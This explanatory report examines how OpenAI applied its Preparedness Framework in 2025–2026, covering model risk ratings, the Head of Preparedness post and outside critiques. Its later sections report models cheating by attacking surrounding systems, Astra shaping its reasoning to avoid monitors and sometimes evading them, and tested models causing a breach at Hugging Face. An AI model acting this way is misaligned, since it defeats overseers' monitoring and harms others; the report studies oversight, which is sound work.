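OpenAI's compliance with the security requirement is harder to check. Version 2 requires a High model to have security controls that meet a High standard, to prevent theft of the model. In the card, OpenAI described its protections in general terms, such as access controls and a programme to detect insider threats. In *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, observed that with this release, OpenAI's claim that a model was safe depended for the first time on its safeguards and not just on the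 model's limited abilities. He wanted the company to say whether it believed it had met the High security standard, although he thought the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim.

He also criticised OpenAI for saying nothing about misalignment, the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions. This may not have broken a rule, because in version 2 of the framework OpenAI lists a misalignment report only as a "potential response" to a model that can carry out long attacks without human direction. OpenAI does not make clear when that response becomes compulsory.

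### GPT-5 and the coding models

OpenAI rated at least four more releases High in biology before the end of 2025. It rated all of them below High in cybersecurity.

| Release | Date in 2025 | What OpenAI reported about the SAG |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July | Recommended the High rating in biology and found the safeguards sufficient |
| GPT-5 (its reasoning model) | 7 August | Recommended the High rating in biology and found the safeguards sufficient |
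| GPT-5-Codex | September | OpenAI cited the recommendation on GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 18 November | Judged the model below High in cybersecurity and recommended harder tests |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December | Judged the model below High in cybersecurity, together with leadership |

The GPT-5 decision is good evidence that OpenAI was not simply looking for reasons to avoid a High rating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), SecureBio found the model about as capable in biology as o3, which OpenAI had released in April without that rating. OpenAI still treated GPT-5 as High, extended the safeguards to outside developers who build products on its models, and warned that it might ask them for identity information or cut off their access.

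Version 2 lets OpenAI decide whether a release needs outside testing, but the company arranged a good deal of it for GPT-5. METR, a research nonprofit, studied the model for three weeks, with some access to its reasoning and with background information from OpenAI. METR thought GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to significantly sabotage AI development, or to copy itself and survive outside human control.

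METR also pointed out that testing a model just before release can be too late. A company may use the model internally for some time before selling it, and thieves could steal it then. If METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed. Under version 2, OpenAI promises to test earlier in development if its forecasts justify it, so this protection depends on good forecasting.

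Cybersecurity was a harder problem. According to OpenAI's analysis, past attacks that caused severe harm had required three skills: finding advanced and useful exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or escape detection. The company matched one test to each skill.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on hacking puzzles and 80% on exploiting real flaws in web applications, and it completed seven of eight simulated network attacks. But in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI argued that excellent results on all three tests were "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. The puzzles tested isolated skills, the second test covered only web applications, and the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack.

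These are sensible objections, and other evidence supported OpenAI's position. Irregular, a security firm, found the model no better at attacks than GPT-5. But OpenAI's position also meant that a poor score could rule out a High rating, while no score could require one. The rating depended on judgement, which version 2 allows, and leadership and a committee it had appointed made that judgement.

OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was the third coding model in a row to improve sharply on one of the company's core cybersecurity tests. OpenAI used the same three kinds of test as in November, although the SAG had recommended harder ones. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the SAG and leadership reviewed the results and concluded that the model was not consistent enough to count as High. OpenAI published the addendum on 18 December, the date on the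 earliest known copy of the listing for a new Head of Preparedness.

OpenAI therefore used different standards of proof in the two areas. In biology, it treated a model as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but in cybersecurity it treated similar uncertainty as a reason to stay below High. In February 2026, OpenAI applied the precautionary standard to cybersecurity too, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Under that standard, the November and December models might also have been High.

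OpenAI had a possible motive for treating cybersecurity differently from biology. A High rating in cybersecurity would have required further safeguards before the company's own staff could use the model on a large scale, while a High rating in biology did not. Nothing public shows that this influenced the SAG, and the November and December models may have been further from the threshold than the biology models were. But OpenAI did not explain why it was cautious about biology and waited for stronger evidence in cybersecurity.

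### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

On 14 April 2025, about three weeks after Candela left the team, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The company told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and would not get a separate system card. OpenAI's announcement advertised major improvements in programming and following instructions over GPT-4o, its flagship multimodal model. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the company had committed to testing frontier models before release and publishing the results.

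The explanation has some basis, since OpenAI already had reasoning models that were better at difficult problems. But OpenAI decides for itself what "frontier" means. Version 2 of the framework, published the next day, covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It gives o1 and o3 as examples but does not define the term. OpenAI also promises in it to publish test results only for "major deployments", another term the company can interpret.

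The same kind of problem had arisen while Candela still headed the team. In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. The safety report described deep research as a frontier model, so OpenAI could not have used the excuse it later gave for GPT-4.1, that it was not a frontier model.

### Faster testing

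Shortly before the GPT-4.1 release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A company spokesperson responded that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair. According to The Decoder, Heidecke credited automation for what he called "a good balance".

The report and the reply can both be right. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, so a shorter test isn't necessarily a worse one. But studies with human participants, like the team's 2024 work on biological threats, are still slow, and an expert needs time to find a new model's weaknesses.

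OpenAI made the faster approach official in version 2. Automated tests became routine for every model the framework covers, and slower "deep dives" would occasionally check that the automated results were sound. The company argued that it was releasing models more often and needed methods that could keep up. Candela led the work on version 2, so the choice did not result from his absence. The pressure to test quickly also predated version 2, as the launch of GPT-4o had shown.

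Some outside testers had more than a few days to test during the vacancy. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, and FAR.AI spread its work on ChatGPT agent over two weeks. It is therefore unlikely that OpenAI had cut all its safety testing to a few days, though these periods don't show how long its own staff had.

### The promise to test fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated, but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was referring to OpenAI's promise in version 1 to test models that it had fine-tuned, meaning given extra training after they were finished, for specific kinds of misuse. A model with extra training in biology might reveal dangerous abilities that the ordinary version does not.

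In version 2, OpenAI promises to match its tests to the access attackers are likely to have. For example, it would fine-tune a model if it planned to release the weights (the numbers that make the model work), because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model. For other models, it tests a version that rarely refuses requests. Removing refusals shows what a model will do, but adds no new knowledge about weapons.

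OpenAI reasons that attackers who can't retrain a model won't benefit from whatever retraining would add. This holds only if nobody steals the weights, which is one reason the security standard matters. METR's work on GPT-5 also partly supports Adler, because METR thought models closer to dangerous levels would need more rigorous testing, perhaps including stronger fine-tuning.

Adler was right that OpenAI made the change quietly. In its list of changes, OpenAI described the new approach to testing as "more detail" and did not mention that it had narrowed a promise. But the promise may have meant little in practice, because Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that OpenAI had ignored the part about fine-tuned versions while version 1 was in force. If he was right, OpenAI broke this commitment while the Preparedness team had a head, and then removed it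 from the text.

### What outside readers made of version 2

Most outside criticism of version 2 concerned its wording, and the two most detailed assessments reached similar conclusions by different methods.

The more formal analysis, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), uses affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for the people who use it. It goes through version 2 passage by passage and rates how strongly each one pushes OpenAI's leadership, the SAG or the SSC towards some action. The scale includes "allow", "encourage", "request" and "demand", where a demand means something nobody can work around.

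They also compared version 2 with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT from the research literature. Version 2 requests some testing in three of these categories and some research in three more. In the other 18, it only allows OpenAI to test. They concluded that version 2 requires nothing and that it allows the chief executive to ignore all of the SAG's advice.

The conclusion about the chief executive is well founded, because version 2 lets leadership decide without the SAG. Some of the others are weaker:

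- **No demands.** Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is only a PDF file. By that standard, no company's voluntary policy could demand anything. The finding separates voluntary rules from enforceable ones, but it cannot show whether OpenAI's rules are weaker than a competitor's.
- **Medium risk.** They argue that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous capabilities, because version 2 drops that level. But version 1 had also allowed such releases, and OpenAI explained that the lower levels had played no practical part in its work.
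- **The board.** They write that Altman helped to lead the SSC, which would undermine its independence. They relied on an announcement from May 2024, and he had left the committee by that September.
- **Missing risks.** Many of the 18 remaining categories, such as bias and false information, are matters that OpenAI tests outside the framework, as Coggins and colleagues acknowledge.

Stein-Perlman compared version 2 of the framework with version 1 and judged whether each rule could work. He thought version 2 was clearly better organised. Version 1 had measured safeguards by retesting the protected model, which he considered a serious mistake. A protected model usually refuses a plain request for dangerous help, so it appears safe, but a determined user may find a way around the refusal. OpenAI also called the old method "flawed" and now promises to test each safeguard directly, as it did for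 ChatGPT agent.

He also welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objected that OpenAI never specifies how certain it must be that a safeguard works. It promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could describe almost any level of protection. He found the thresholds unclear as well. A model is rated High in biology if it can help "novices" create a known threat, but OpenAI does not say whether that means nearly all novices or one in ten thousand. This ambiguity makes it harder to know what would have counted as definitive evidence about ChatGPT agent.

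He worried that a model could make human hackers far more effective before it could automate their work, and that OpenAI might still rate it below High in cybersecurity. This concern proved relevant in November, when OpenAI treated the automation of whole attacks as one of the three skills needed for severe harm.

The two assessments disagree about a clause on competitors. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. Before doing so, it must confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. Coggins and colleagues saw the clause as support for the idea that companies will compete by cutting safety. Stein-Perlman did not trust OpenAI to meet the conditions, but he preferred a conditional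 public promise to no public promise.

Stein-Perlman was as pessimistic about the balance of power as Coggins and colleagues. He advised readers to think of OpenAI as "doing whatever leadership wants", and did not expect the SAG, the SSC or the board to object successfully.

Neither Coggins and colleagues nor Stein-Perlman blamed the vacancy. Coggins and colleagues studied the three bodies with formal roles, and filling the post would not have changed any of their findings. Stein-Perlman's objections to vague standards also concern the framework's text. His complaint that version 2 hardly mentions forecasting what future models will be able to do is the only criticism closely connected to the vacancy. An active head could have kept that forecasting going even after the framework no longer required the team to do it.

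### What a head could have changed

A head of Preparedness could not have forced OpenAI to delay a model. If the SAG had wanted GPT-5.2-Codex treated as High and leadership had refused, a head could only have argued with leadership. OpenAI kept to its launch date for GPT-4o when Mądry was in charge of the team.

In 2025, a head could probably have helped most by challenging the cybersecurity ratings. Someone responsible for all the risk areas would have been well placed to ask why uncertainty led to a High rating in biology but not in cybersecurity. A head could also have pressed for harder tests earlier in the year, so that the SAG did not have to judge the November model with tests it already considered too easy. Agarwal could raise the same points as chair of the SAG, but her committee depended on other teams to build the tests. Leadership might still have chosen the lower rating, but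 it would have had to do so against better evidence.

A head of Preparedness could also have closed some of the gaps in OpenAI's public reports. Without changing version 2 of the framework, OpenAI could have stated whether ChatGPT agent's security met the High standard. It could also have published a short system card for GPT-4.1. A named person might have taken on these small decisions, which would have been easy for leadership to accept.

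In a serious dispute, a head of Preparedness might have mattered most to the board, which can overrule leadership but was no longer promised the team's monthly report. A head who believed a model was dangerous could have tried to warn the SSC. But the head would have worked for the leadership whose decision was in question, and OpenAI had already moved one head, Mądry, to other work.

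## What happened to the post after it was filled?

Dylan Scandinaro became Head of Preparedness in early February 2026 and left about six months later, apparently at the end of July. The post was vacant before and after his tenure, so readers can compare how OpenAI applied the Preparedness Framework with and without a head.

### Scandinaro's six months

Scandinaro had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees who thought OpenAI was too focused on products and not careful enough. Altman announced the hire on X and called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. He wrote that strong safety measures were essential because OpenAI was working on "extremely powerful models", and that he and Scandinaro would make changes across the company.

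In a separate post, Scandinaro acknowledged the technology's great potential benefits but warned of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm", adding, "There's a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it!"

The post had never carried enough authority to make company-wide changes, and OpenAI does not seem to have added any. OpenAI said when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document refers readers to the appendix of version 2 for details of who decides on a release, and that appendix does not mention the head or the team. Scandinaro worked under the same rules as had applied during the vacancy.

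OpenAI became more cautious in its cybersecurity ratings, starting with GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the clearest change in how it used those rules, but it came too early to be Scandinaro's doing. The Decoder mentioned a new coding model's High rating in its report on the hire, so OpenAI had made the decision by the time Scandinaro arrived, or within days.

By May, this kind of caution had become a more general practice. OpenAI wrote in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Scandinaro may have contributed to this practice, but little is public about what the new head did.

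### Safety moves under research

In July 2026, news came out that Johannes Heidecke was leaving OpenAI. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wired report on a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title had expanded to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems while the company looked for a permanent head.

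Stan describes Glaese's role as newly created, but Lilian Weng had held almost the same title in 2024, when she and Candela took over Preparedness. Stan also says this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

The merger could help the people who test models, because they would learn earlier what the researchers were building. It could also weaken them, because an executive responsible for both research and safety has to weigh a delay against her own department's progress, while a separate safety executive can leave the case against a delay to somebody else. Since OpenAI had placed the Head of Preparedness inside Safety Systems, Scandinaro had presumably lost a manager, and the next one would have an extra layer of management above them. Within about three weeks, Scandinaro had left the post too.

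### Did OpenAI disband the team?

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas of risk, such as biology and cybersecurity, and Scandinaro would study the implications of AI that can improve itself. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its sale of shares to the public. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

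The timing drew attention because, earlier that summer, OpenAI models under test had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* says the decision came just days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. No public evidence shows that the incident caused the change, and OpenAI cited cost and focus as its reasons.

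An OpenAI spokesperson denied the main claim, telling several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". Engadget corrected its story and apologised, saying it now understood that the only change to the team was that Scandinaro was no longer its head.

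In an update to *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. She also admitted that her publication should have asked OpenAI for comment before running its own story.

In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different risks, and nobody disputes that Scandinaro had given up the post. Engadget's article mentions "staff cuts", but Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The remaining dispute is whether the people doing the work still belong to one unit called Preparedness. If three leaders report separately to the head of a much larger department, outsiders would struggle to tell whether they run one team or three. OpenAI has not published an organisation chart, which would settle the question.

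OpenAI did not name the three leaders. Scandinaro, whose new work is on AI self-improvement, could be the leader for that area, but this has not been reported. Like Mądry two years earlier, Scandinaro moved from running the team to research on an important subject. No quarrel has been reported in either case.

OpenAI had not publicly named a successor by early December 2026, and the title had gone unused for about four months. The spokesperson's statement in August did not mention plans to appoint one. Scandinaro had the shortest tenure of the three heads.

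### How the new arrangement differs from that of April 2025

OpenAI had also divided the work when Candela left, but along different lines.

| | April 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI divided the work | By task: capabilities, evaluations and safeguards | By risk: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, AI self-improvement |
| Executive the team leaders reported to | Not disclosed | Saachi Jain |
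| Person OpenAI named as in charge | Sandhini Agarwal, for governance, as chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Saachi Jain, for all three areas |
| How the public found out | A journalist asked about Candela | The Financial Times reported it |

The 2026 arrangement makes it clearer who is responsible. A leader for biology can follow a danger from working out how an attack might happen, through testing, to safeguards. Under the 2025 division, each of those steps could fall to a different team, and OpenAI did not identify anyone below the top of the company who had to connect them.

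Dividing the work by risk among three leaders makes it harder to keep standards consistent. Their standards could easily diverge, as OpenAI's standards for biology and cybersecurity had in 2025. Constantin objected in her original article that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI's reply partly answers this, because Jain can compare the three areas. But Jain also runs the department that builds many of the safeguards, which is the same conflict of interest Heidecke had.

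It is unclear whether Jain's own position was permanent. In July, Jain was the interim head of Safety Systems, but in August the spokesperson called Jain "head of safety", without "interim". OpenAI may have stopped looking for Heidecke's replacement, or the spokesperson may only have shortened the title.

### The first model rated Critical

On 7 August, about a week after Scandinaro left the post, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards for a Critical model during development, whatever its plans for release. It had never needed to use this part of the framework before, and had rated earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High in cybersecurity.

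According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model acted as an agent, including in training and tests, and said it would ask government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power the monitored work required. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, OpenAI expected them to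 pause the activity.

These steps were expensive, but only some of them can be attributed to the framework. The pause on Astra work that did not meet the new controls follows directly from the rule on Critical models. OpenAI attributed the broader slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's results. It also went beyond what version 2 required by applying the new monitoring to training runs and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, which it had rated only High.

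The pause also suggests that OpenAI's forecasts came too late. The company reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of evaluations and then had to stop work because some necessary controls were missing. In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz had worried that a company might stop only once it already had a critical model.

The incident suggests a similar weakness in forecasting. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. Forecasting was originally the Preparedness team's job, and the team had a head for nearly all of the six months before August, but this did not prevent either surprise.

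### From warning to release in four weeks

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

The evidence was much stronger than what OpenAI had used for its coding models in late 2025. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did far better than Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

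The company now had cybersecurity tests that could support a rating as well as rule one out, unlike in November 2025. Scandinaro's months in charge may have helped. But the test built from recent flaws included some from August, so the testers must have finished it when they no longer had a head.

OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The company had restarted its largest training run on 28 August. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

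The published results give some support to that judgement. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also simulated a task in which a model could cheat by attacking the systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI had seen this mostly in tests that asked for such behaviour, and it found Astra better behaved than Sol overall. But monitoring was the backup if the model's training failed, and it had become less reliable with Astra, the first model that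 OpenAI rated Critical.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the release met the framework's standard for safeguards, which Zach Stein-Perlman had criticised in 2025 as too vague. OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group in either September post. The framework had delayed a model, which no one could show it had done in 2025, but it is still not known to have stopped a release that leadership wanted.

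### A framework under revision

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and needed to go beyond the current version. Press reports called this a rewrite. Version 2 focuses on what must happen before a release, but it had become clear that summer that a model could do damage during testing, before its release. OpenAI now wanted one set of rules to cover both training and release.

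OpenAI described parts of the new approach over the autumn. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to make the practices official.

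OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides safeguards into three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release. A model needs a review before moving to the next stage, and safety cases are now part of the process. Models are trained without internet access, and OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

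The reviews fill a gap in version 2 of the framework, which covered a model's move from research to internal use in less detail than its release. But OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version by early December. A company can drop a practice it described in a blog post without changing any rule, so the revised framework will show how much of this OpenAI is willing to commit to.

The group of people checking the company's work also changed in September, when Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director with his expertise is better able to ask for evidence that nobody has offered.

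In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They would work on site in a secure environment, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Their assessments could provide some of the independent criticism that an internal head of Preparedness would find difficult to offer.

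OpenAI also continued to lose safety staff. In October, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, had quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants.

### Did the framework's force depend on having a head?

OpenAI did not apply the framework more strictly when it had a head and less strictly when it had none.

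| Period | Head of Preparedness | How OpenAI used the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Late March 2025 to early February 2026 | None | Treated several models as High in biology; kept its coding models below High in cybersecurity in late 2025 |
| Early February to the end of July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Treated models as High in cybersecurity; kept version 2 as the foundation of its approach |
| August to early December 2026 | None named | Paused work on Astra, rated it Critical, delayed it and released it; began revising the framework |

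OpenAI applied its framework most strictly just after the post fell vacant. This is good evidence that the company could act on a serious test result without a head of Preparedness, and evidence against the view that an empty post means it has abandoned its rules. More capable models and a public security failure explain its behaviour better than staffing does. Since January 2026, California's law had also given the company more reason to follow its published framework.

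The comparison is much weaker evidence that a head makes no difference. One week is too short for a manager's absence to show. OpenAI had also strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February, so in August it may have relied on work that Scandinaro had led. The period with a head was also short, and it ended before OpenAI made its hardest decision. Nobody knows whether Scandinaro would have argued for holding Astra back for longer than four weeks if still in the post.
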